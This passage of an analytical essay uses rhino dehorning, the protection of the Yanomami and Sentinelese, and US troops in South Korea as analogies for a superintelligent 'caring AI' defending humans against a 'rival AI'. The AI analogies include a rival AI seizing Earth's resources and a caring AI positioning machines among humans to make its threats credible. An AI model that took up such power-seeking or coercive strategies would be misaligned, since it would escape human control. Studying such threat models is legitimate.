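Rhinos in southern Africa find their own food and live mostly on land that reserves already keep for wildlife. Guarding them is expensive because poachers can sell their horns. In *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) studied 11 reserves in and around Kruger National Park. The reserves spent at least $74 million on protecting rhinos from 2017 to 2021, or $3,120 per rhino per year. The study doesn't include the cost of husbandry, so it can't give an exact ratio of guarding to upkeep. Poachers still killed 1,985 rhinos between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population each year.

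Most of the money went on detecting and catching poachers. The reserves had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers at any one time, installed 671 cameras, and gave 5,562 lie-detector tests, after which they dismissed 129 staff. These efforts contributed to over 700 arrests. Yet Kuiper and colleagues found no statistical evidence that any of the ten kinds of guarding they examined had reduced poaching, though the data were too sparse to rule out a benefit. Poaching gangs got inside information from corrupt staff, and the courts often released suspects on bail. Corruption lowers θ, because a ranger offsets very little of the poachers' effort if they know the ranger's route.

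Eight reserves also removed the horns of 2,284 rhinos. A vet sedates the rhino and a team cuts off both horns with a chainsaw. The horns grow back, so the team repeats this about every 18 months. Seven of the reserves dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two: two in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022. The researchers could therefore check whether poaching at each reserve fell suddenly when its own rhinos were dehorned. An unrelated change across the region would be unlikely to match all of those dates.

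Poaching fell by 78 per cent after dehorning (95 per cent credible interval 38 to 92 per cent). A second model, which covered all the reserves and compared dehorning with the other measures, estimated a fall of about 75 per cent. Dehorning used 1.2 per cent of the protection budget. The reserves didn't choose at random when to dehorn, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would give, but the drop was large and came soon after dehorning.

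The contest formula helps explain why such a small outlay could have such a large effect. If a defence is too weak to deter attacks completely, cutting the prize to a quarter helps exactly as much as quadrupling the defence. Quadrupling the guards would have cost almost $9,400 more per rhino per year, while dehorning costs $570 per operation, or $380 a year if repeated every 18 months. Poachers also entered the reserves less often after dehorning, as the formula predicts when there is less to gain.

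Dehorning leaves 5 to 15 cm of horn, because vets can't cut below the growth plate. Poachers killed 111 dehorned rhinos, 107 of them in Kruger National Park in 2022 and 2023. Only about half of the park's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and poachers killed horned and dehorned animals there at similar rates. Kuiper and colleagues think that if nobody had guarded the rhinos, poachers would probably have kept killing them for the stumps, as the formula also predicts.

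There are signs that some poachers moved to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park, another South African reserve. Nobody knows how well dehorning would work if poachers had no horned rhinos left within reach. This kind of displacement could be harmless to humans, because a rival AI that gave up on Earth's rock might mine Mercury, where nobody lives.

The study supports reducing what attackers can gain over adding guards, at least where guards are ineffective and the valuable part is easy to remove. This would be harder to do for people, who would have to leave Earth's surface to give up its sunlight, than for rhinos, which can stay where they are without their horns. Poachers also have no use for a live rhino as a hostage, so the study doesn't test defences against extortion.

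### Gold under the forest, and an island with little to take

Some isolated peoples need almost nothing from the state except protection from outsiders. The Yanomami of northern Brazil have traditionally hunted, gathered and grown their own food. About 27,000 of them live on 9.6 million hectares of forest, an area slightly larger than Portugal, according to Jornal Panorama Minas' *Ações federais garantem proteção, cidadania e preservação na maior terra indígena*. After illegal gold miners moved in, malaria and malnutrition became so severe that Brazil declared a health emergency in January 2023 and set out to remove the miners.

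Over two years the government released R$1.7 billion in emergency credits. The largest known part is the R$1,062,231,956 that Brazil's planning ministry (Ministério do Planejamento e Orçamento) asked the president for in *EM nº 00008/2024 MPO* (2024), to divide among eight ministries. Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian news site, reports that R$370 million of this was for the armed forces and security, and that the government acted because the president of the Supreme Court had ordered it to provide the money. The credit came to about R$13,700 per Yanomami person for the armed forces and security and R$25,600 for everything else.

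Some of that R$25,600 paid for protection rather than upkeep. Part of it went to the environment ministry, whose job includes stopping illegal mining. Food aid can also count as protection. The government handed out more than 144,000 food baskets in two years, and people who had fed themselves before the miners came wouldn't have needed most of them if the miners had stayed away. Years of official neglect also contributed to the hunger, so the spending can't be divided cleanly between upkeep and protection. The share that went on protection was probably well above the 35 per cent that the armed forces and security received.

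The operation has been effective so far. The Governo do Brasil (2026) says satellite monitoring showed that the area of active mining fell by 98.77 per cent between March 2024 and January 2026. Agência Brasil's *Malaria deaths in Yanomami territory fall 80% in 2025, government says* (2026) reports that malaria deaths fell by 80.8 per cent from January 2023 to the end of 2025. Better medical care may explain some of the fall in deaths, since the emergency response brought in doctors as well as soldiers.

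The government also estimates that the miners lost more than R$642 million. If the R$370 million were all that Brazil spent on security, it would have inflicted about R$1.70 of losses for each real spent. If the whole R$1.06 billion counted as defence, the figure would be about R$0.60. These ratios are only a rough guide to θ, because the operation also drew on ordinary budgets and miners' losses aren't the same as what they spend on getting in. But they suggest that a state with an army and satellites may have to spend about as much as it takes from a scattered group of miners.

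Brazil still has to guard the Yanomami's land even though most of the miners have gone, because the gold is still in the ground. It had carried out 9,000 enforcement actions by January 2026, when little active mining remained, and the total had reached 10,052 by 23 April (Governo do Brasil, 2026). If the price of gold rises, the land will become more tempting to miners even if nothing about the Yanomami has changed. Wildlife reserves can deter poachers by sawing off rhinos' horns, but Brazil couldn't remove the gold without doing the damage it is trying to prevent.

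The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, and reject nearly all contact with outsiders. They feed themselves, and India mostly leaves them alone. Indian law bans outsiders from the island and the water close to it, and patrols enforce the ban. These patrols also guard other waters nearby, so it is hard to say what India spends on this island alone. Fishermen sometimes come close, but nobody has found gold there that would attract miners, and India has never needed anything like Brazil's 10,000 enforcement actions.

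The contrast fits the idea that a more valuable prize needs more defence, but the two places also differ in other ways. North Sentinel is one small island, whereas miners can enter the Yanomami territory by river or plane at thousands of places. The sea makes intruders easy to notice, and the Sentinelese shoot arrows at people who land, so the island's defence is more effective, in addition to facing a smaller threat. If somebody found gold there, India might have to guard the island much more heavily, but probably not as heavily as Brazil guards the Yanomami territory, which is the size of a country.

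Having little worth taking also doesn't keep everyone away. In 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau paid fishermen to take him to North Sentinel so he could convert its people, and the Sentinelese killed him. Visitors like him could do enormous harm without taking anything, since the Sentinelese probably have little immunity to common diseases. A rival AI that wants something other than Earth's resources could likewise harm humans without taking anything from them.

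In both countries the protector is far stronger than the intruders, which makes these cases easier than one with two equal AIs. The miners also had no need to kill the Yanomami. Much of the harm was a side effect of digging for gold, so this case is closest to a rival AI whose industry ruins Earth by accident. Even against such weak opponents, protecting the Yanomami, who had once needed very little from the state, cost hundreds of millions of reais.

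### An ally that serves other purposes

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, partly to deter an attack by North Korea. South Korea is rich and feeds itself, so the troops provide protection but not upkeep. *Burden Sharing* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the US military committed $13.4 billion to its permanent presence there from 2016 through 2019. South Korea provided $5.8 billion in cash and in kind over the same four years.

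The $13.4 billion is about $3.35 billion a year, but it leaves out troops who rotate through South Korea and the agencies that supply the bases with fuel and food. The Center for International Policy's *The True Cost of the U.S. Military in South Korea* uses higher estimates of pay and benefits, and puts the cost at $5.58 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, after subtracting South Korea's contribution. It also estimates that keeping a soldier there costs about $25,000 a year more than at a comparable base in the United States. For the 24,500 service members it counts, the difference is only about $0.6 billion a year.

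The price of protecting South Korea depends on what the United States would otherwise do with the troops. It could save most of the $5.58 billion by disbanding them, but bringing them home would save closer to $0.6 billion, and less at first because they would need new housing.

Even that assumes the troops are there only for South Korea's sake. GAO identified six benefits that the United States gets from its forces in Japan and South Korea, including regional stability, stronger alliances and a quicker response to crises. Seven of the nine outside experts it interviewed considered regional stability the most important. If those benefits are worth more to the United States than the troops cost, protecting South Korea costs nothing extra, but if they are worth very little, nearly the whole bill is for protection. We can't tell from an audit how much of the spending a government would have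 chosen anyway.

The figures exclude American nuclear weapons, which the United States also promises to use to defend South Korea if necessary. It built them mainly to protect itself, so it needs few more to protect an ally too. Of the real cases, this is the closest to a caring AI that shelters people behind defences it already needs. It is difficult to make the promise believable, but the American troops in South Korea help. There are only a twentieth as many of them as South Korea's 570,000 active-duty forces, but Washington would find it very hard to ignore an attack that killed thousands of Americans. One of the experts told GAO that the willingness to put American troops at risk reassures allies.

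In Bosnia, having troops within an enemy's reach made governments more reluctant to use force, the opposite of the effect in South Korea. The difference was what each side expected to happen if the troops were attacked. The peacekeepers in Bosnia came from countries that didn't want to join the war, while the Americans in South Korea come from a country that is committed by treaty to fight and has the forces to do so. A caring AI could make its threats more credible by placing some of its own valuable machines among humans, but only if rivals already believed that it would fight for those machines.

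Protection that depends on the protector's other interests can also change when those interests do. In 2004, President George W. Bush ordered 12,000 troops out of South Korea for the war in Iraq (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-South Korea Alliance*, 2026). *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea* (Pitas, Lawder and Kim, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the Pentagon in August to "substantially reduce" joint exercises. Lieutenant General Joe Hilbert, who commands the American army in the country, says his troops must be ready to deploy elsewhere if ordered (Korea Times, *US troops in S. Korea must be ready for missions beyond peninsula*, 2026). Two of the experts GAO interviewed had warned that sending these forces to other emergencies could weaken their effect on North Korea.

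In November, experts in Washington said that Trump might see a plan to give South Korea wartime command of its own forces as a step towards withdrawing American troops (The Korea Times' *Trump may view OPCON transfer as path to US troop withdrawal* (2026)). Congress has tried to make the commitment firmer with a law for the 2026 fiscal year, which bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the force below 28,500 troops until 60 days after it certifies, among other things, that the cut serves American security. A caring AI might bind itself in a similar way, so that it couldn't quickly move its defences away from humans when it wanted them elsewhere, but the restriction would have to be harder to lift than this one to be of much use.

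South Korea would have other options if the Americans left. It had the world's 11th-largest military budget in 2024, and in 2026 it is due to contribute about $1.19 billion towards the American forces. Humans protected by a superintelligence would have no comparable army and little to pay with.
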